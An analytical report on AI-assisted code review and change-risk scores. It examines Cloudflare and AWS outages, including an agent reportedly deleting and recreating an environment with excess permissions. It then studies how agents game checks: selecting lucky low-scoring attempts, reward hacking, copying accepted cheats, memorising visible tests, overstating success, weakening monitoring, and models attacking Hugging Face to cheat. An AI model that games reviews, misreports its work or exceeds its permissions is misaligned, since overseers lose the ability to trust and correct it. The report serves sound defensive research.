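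Cloudflare's engineers turned off the tool through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had existed for years, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors until engineers reversed the change 25 minutes later.

The second change had a safer purpose than the first. Most reviewers would probably have approved it, and a score based only on the edit would have rated it low-risk. A rule requiring human review of every instant, network-wide change would have covered it, though the reviewer might still have missed the bug. A staged release would almost certainly have contained the fault, because errors began as soon as the setting arrived.

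#### The repairs, and a change that passed review

By May 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and can roll them back automatically. Cloudflare reports that most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once. It has also divided some services by customer group, so that a faulty release affects some free customers first.

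Cloudflare combines this with AI code review across its codebase. The AI compares each change with engineering rules, and a possible violation triggers extra human review. One rule bans the shortcut that made the software crash in November instead of handling the oversized file. Cloudflare believes such rules would have prevented both outages by rejecting the faulty code before it merged. That's plausible, but the company wrote the rules after learning what had gone wrong, and it hasn't published how many faults the AI misses. The rules would also have caught only the old weaknesses in the programs, not the permission change or the switched-off tool that exposed them.

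Cloudflare's outage in February 2026 shows that review is not always enough to prevent an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new task meant to delete customers' internet address ranges once they were due for removal. The task's request left one value blank, so the server returned every address range instead of only those awaiting deletion, and the task started deleting them all.

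The code had passed review and initial tests, but both had focused on customers making the request, not programs. In 50 minutes, the fault took about 1,100 of 4,306 address ranges off the internet. The rest stayed online because the task worked through the ranges gradually and an engineer stopped it before it reached them. Customers could restore some of the ranges themselves, but about 300 had also lost their settings, which engineers finished rebuilding about five hours after the first failures.

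Cloudflare now intends to add an automatic cut-off that stops deletions when they are too fast or too widespread. A policy check could apply the same idea earlier by blocking any execution plan that deletes more than a few items. That check wouldn't have worked in Cloudflare's case, because a program that was already running made the deletions and there was no plan to inspect beforehand.

The change was part of Cloudflare's effort to make configuration safer by replacing a risky manual process with an automated one. Giving reliability work a lower risk score because of its purpose would have repeated the mistake engineers made in December, when they trusted a switch that looked harmless.

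### The AWS disruption of December 2025

The best-known case involving an AI coding tool is also the most disputed. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system was down for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", a larger-scale version of the action hidden in the encryption edit.

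Amazon blames the disruption on user error, not AI. It says the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which could have led to the same problem with any tool or a manual action. It also calls the event extremely limited. Only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, failed, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a spokesperson who said the disruption was in mainland China and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon rejects the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage as entirely false.

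The two accounts disagree more about who was to blame than about where the weakness was. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that Kiro normally needed two people's approval to push changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which allowed more than anyone expected. If so, Amazon already required more human review than most companies do, but the agent's action didn't go through that review. A risk score wouldn't have helped either, because it can assess only the changes that people and agents submit for scoring.

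Tighter permissions would have been the most direct protection, because an agent that can propose a deletion but not carry it out must go through the gate. Staging the change within the region might not have helped if the agent deleted the only copy of the environment, although the separation between AWS regions did limit the damage to one region.

After the disruption, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This seems to require a person to decide who can make changes in production, which would help even when nobody reads the individual changes.

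#### Whether Amazon added a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had outages, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and in a separate statement it denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

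The causes are disputed as well. According to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026), a draft document for an internal meeting listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

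By Amazon's account, a person made the change behind that incident, so a rule requiring senior approval for AI-written code would not have covered it. NDTV describes a different policy, first reported by Business Insider, under which Amazon would temporarily add "controlled friction" to changes affecting about 335 of its most important retail systems. This policy is compatible with Amazon's denial because it selects changes by the system they could damage, whether or not an AI tool was involved. It would also be easier to enforce, because a company can list its critical systems but can't reliably tell from an edited setting whether the engineer got the idea from an AI tool.

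## Whether agents can game the score

None of the failures described so far involved an attempt to influence a risk score. But once a score decides which changes skip review, agents and the people who run them benefit from lowering it, and they may be able to do so without making their changes safer.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this happens. Researchers check a score on one set of systems and find that it tracks quality. Developers then build new systems to do well on the score, and the original check no longer applies to them. A team that tests a risk score on old changes has the same problem if whoever wrote those changes had no reason to lower the score.

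A risk score can lose its meaning in three ways:

- **Selection:** an agent makes several attempts and submits the one with the lowest score, which may only have been lucky.
- **Training or feedback:** rewards for low scores teach agents to produce whatever lowers the score.
- **Deception:** an agent knows about a problem and presents the change as safe.

### The cost of changing a score

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Moritz Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting contestants. The Contestant can then alter the features the rule uses, and does so if acceptance is worth more than the effort or expense of altering them. The Jury wants its decisions to match the Contestant's true quality, which the alterations don't affect.

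Suppose a gate merges changes that score 40 or less out of 100, and authors will do enough work to lower a score by 10 points. Changes that would have scored up to 50 now pass. The team can restore the old limit by lowering the threshold to 30, but changes that score between 30 and 40 will then wait for review even if their authors did nothing to lower the score. To set the new threshold, the team also has to know how far authors can lower their scores. An agent can rewrite a change in minutes, so it can probably lower the score further than a busy engineer would.

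Hardt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find even a nearly optimal rule when the costs of alteration can take any form. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to rules that are only locally optimal, under a similar assumption. A team therefore can't count on computing a threshold that resists gaming.

An author can lower a risk score without gaming it, for example by removing an unnecessary edit to a critical service, which also lowers the risk. A risk score works best if the easiest way to lower it is to make the change safer. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which rates AI reviewers by whether developers act on their suggestions, similarly acknowledges that the most sophisticated way to raise its score would be to make better suggestions, which is what the benchmark is meant to encourage.

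### Choosing the best of several attempts

Suppose half of a score's variance reflects true risk and the other half is noise. An agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and submits the one with the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations below the average. True risk falls by only half as much, because the other half of the improvement is luck:

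| Attempts | Fall in score | Fall in true risk | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

All figures are in standard deviations of the score. In this example, selection makes the submitted change safer, but by less than the score suggests. If a team has calibrated its score on similar changes, its predicted probabilities would still be right, because the calibration already accounts for the noise.

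If an agent's ten attempts at a task are all equally dangerous, the differences between their risk scores are noise, and choosing the lowest-scoring attempt doesn't make the change safer. For example, deleting a function that the nightly billing job needs will break the job however the agent writes the change. If a task's true risk is one standard deviation above average and the gate merges the half of changes with the lowest risk scores, a single attempt would pass about 16% of the time. The lowest-scoring of ten attempts would pass about 82% of the time and be just as dangerous.

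In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observed selection causing harm when it was based on tests rather than a risk score. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that used those features together. In one setup, a search program repeatedly prompted an agent for new versions and favoured those that passed the most visible tests.

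The agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose a later version that had memorised the answers to the visible tests. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such blatant cases were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. More searching didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the models tested are no longer the newest, so current agents may do better.

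An agent can select for low risk scores only if it, or the software running it, receives the score and tries again. Meta's RACER retries after failed builds and tests, but Adams and colleagues don't mention it retrying after a high risk score. A team could introduce this kind of selection by accident if it treated a high score as another error for the agent to fix.

### Training and feedback that reward low scores

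Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so an agent that cheats successfully during training becomes more likely to cheat again. Rogero (2026) reviews the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

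Several experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which exploit rates rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Rogero describes a test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which the model o3 learned that its grader rewarded different behaviour from what humans had instructed. The model increasingly favoured satisfying the grader as training progressed.

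None of these experiments used a risk score as the reward. If a developer did, the agent would probably learn the easiest way to lower the score, which would sometimes be to write safer code. Studies disagree on whether more capable models are more likely to exploit their graders. Rogero cites two that found they generally are, with exceptions, while Zhao and colleagues found the opposite.

#### Copying cheats that a system has accepted

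Feedback can also affect agents without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got instructions not to cheat and a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong.

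When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that difference could be because teams in which someone had already cheated may have had problems that were easy to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats were in the record. Cheating rose from 44% when the record had no accepted cheats to 96% when it had one.

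If a gate merges a change that exploits a check, later agents may find it in the codebase and copy it. Blocking or reverting the change might not be enough if they can still see it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

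These rates probably overstate the danger for an ordinary gate. Agents could pass Vaid's faulty test only by cheating, whereas an honest change can get a low risk score. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

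### Deliberate deception

An agent can describe its work wrongly by mistake. Deception also requires it to know better, which is much harder to establish.

The most relevant evidence is an analysis of real coding sessions by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which Rogero cites. It found high rates of agents overstating their success and of agents weakening monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. An agent that overstates its success could lower its risk score if the score uses the agent's description of the change.

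Some models also discuss fooling the grader in their written reasoning. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The benchmark's author thinks models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving, so an explicit rationale doesn't prove an intention to deceive. In the most extreme case, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on tests.

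### Whether anyone has gamed a deployed risk score

No published study appears to show an agent gaming a deployed change-risk score, whether through selection, training or deception. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people seem to have looked. Neither Abreu and colleagues nor Adams and colleagues discuss gaming among the limitations of their work at Meta. There is much stronger evidence that agents exploit tests and other graders. How far that evidence applies to a risk score depends partly on the score's inputs.

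| Input | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description and test plan | The author | The wording can change while the code stays the same |
| Tests submitted with the change | The author | They may miss what the author missed |
| Number of files and lines | Mostly the author | The same work can be one change or several |
| The edited code | The author, within the limits of the task | The scoring model may misunderstand what it does |
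| The author's past changes | The author, gradually | Many easy changes can build up a good record |
| Past incidents in the same files | Not the author | New files have no history |
| Errors during a staged release | Not the author | The change is already running |

Meta's fine-tuned language models use only material the change's author supplies, while its regression also uses facts such as past incidents. The language models' advantage over the regression on past changes could therefore shrink if authors began writing to lower their risk scores. Combining the two approaches keeps some information that the author can't rewrite.

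Kurup and colleagues' model uses no history, so it lacks this protection. But it could drop its size features without performing worse, which would give code authors one fewer number to adjust.

#### How people game similar measures

People also respond to measures that affect them. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) gives the example of the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. As it became popular, papers had more co-authors, and researchers cited their own work more. Some of that could have happened without the h-index. There seems to be little direct research on people gaming the size, tests or failure rates of code changes.

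The closest example is the risk questionnaire that some financial institutions use, because people can learn which answers produce a low rating. Authors at Meta also have a reason to lower their scores, because a high score can block a change. According to Abreu and colleagues, an author whose change is blocked sees why it scored high and what might reduce the score. This advice is useful if it leads to safer code, but Meta's trial of extra reviewers couldn't show whether it did, because the trial used the score itself as an outcome.

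The main difference between people and agents is probably how much time and effort it takes them to try to game the score. An engineer who rewrites a change ten times to avoid a 20-minute review has wasted an afternoon, but an agent can do the rewriting while the engineer is at lunch. If many engineers use the same agent, anything it learns about the score affects all their changes at once. But a team can record everything an agent tries, which it can't do with a person.

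### When the same model writes and reviews a change

A language model reviewing a change can miss a fault for the same reason that the agent that wrote the change introduced it, even if the agent isn't trying to game the score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, random choice would give 33%.

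Two reviewers catch fewer faults between them when they make the same errors. If each misses 40% of faults, together they will miss 16% if their errors are independent, but 40% if their errors are identical.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a reviewer from another developer helps catch errors in Claude's work, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

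An apparent advantage can also be due to chance. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), models from two developers each found problems in the same code that the other missed. But two runs of one review design in the same project scored 15 and 20 out of 24, so some of those differences could have appeared between two runs of one model.

#### Bias towards a model's own work

A model may also be too lenient with its own work. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a preference for a model's own answers on a coding benchmark, and this preference grew with answer length.

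Other work suggests the problem is smaller than it looks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resisted corrections to their own drafts when a program could verify that the corrections were right, and found little or no bias. In code review, tests can verify some claims about a change, but not whether its design is sensible.

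The conversation in which a model reviews code may matter more than the choice of model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code patches. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When a model rated a patch in the same conversation where it had written the patch, the AUC fell to between 0.89 and 0.92, mainly because the model rated its failing patches too highly. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch had little effect.

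Running the review in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy first step. A team also has to test the reviewer on patches the same model has just written. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often disappeared when a model rated someone else's work, so a test on old human-written changes could miss it.

Using a different model to review the code should reduce shared errors, but it requires a second supplier and possibly a weaker reviewer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that neither model can check the code against its intended behavior unless someone has written that behavior down. A model from another company could still approve deleting the billing function if nobody had recorded that the billing job needs it.

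### Other defences and their costs

#### Random human audits

Audits of merged changes can reveal that a score has stopped working, because gaming lowers the scores without lowering the share of faulty changes. Suppose a gate merges 10,000 changes a month and people audit 200 of them. If each audit takes an hour at $90, the audits cost $18,000 a month, or $1.80 per merged change, compared with $30 for a review in the earlier example.

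Auditors may be slow to detect gaming. If 1% of merged changes are normally faulty, auditors who check 200 a month and catch every fault would expect to find two faulty changes. Finding six or more would be good evidence of a problem, since that would happen by chance in less than 2% of months. But if gaming tripled the fault rate, they would find that many in only about 55% of months.

Auditors will also miss faults. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of surveyed developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, which is a practical argument for reading a sample carefully.

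Audits may make people more careful, but they don't deter an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. The team could put audit results into the agent's instructions or training, but then the auditors' approval would become another target the agent could game.

#### Inputs that the author can't change

Giving more weight to past incidents and less to descriptions makes a score harder to influence. But it also makes the score less accurate for new projects, and an agent can still make a dangerous edit to a file with no past incidents. Measurements from a staged release are harder to fake, but they are available only after the merge.

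Hidden tests are available earlier, and Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes them. They have to stay hidden because an agent that gets detailed feedback on each failure can start tailoring its work to them. Making more tests visible is a less reliable solution. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

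#### Limits on volume and attempts

Meta's daily caps on each prompt would limit the damage from gaming as well as from ordinary mistakes. But they don't make any single change safer, and they delay good changes once a prompt reaches its cap.

A limit on scored attempts deals with selection more directly. With two attempts instead of ten, the dangerous task in the earlier example would pass 29% of the time instead of 82%. But the limit would also block some attempts that fix real faults. A team could instead let agents retry against the tests without limit, then score only the final version and send it to a person if the score is too high. The agent would never see the score, so it couldn't select for a low one, but it also couldn't use the score to find and fix a risky edit.

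#### Keeping the score out of training

If developers don't reward an agent for low risk scores, the scores are more likely to stay informative. Rogero describes a related result with monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. The monitors helped detect cheating, but when developers made them part of the training reward, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

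A company can keep the score out of its own training data, but it may not know whether its agent's vendor does the same. Leaving the score out may not be enough either, because an agent trained on changes that a gate has merged still learns from the gate's decisions, including its mistakes.

Keeping the score out of training means the agent can't learn from it even when it is right. Developers could instead train the agent on confirmed incidents, which are closer to what the team cares about. But such incidents are too rare to provide many examples, and some would not be confirmed until months after the merge.
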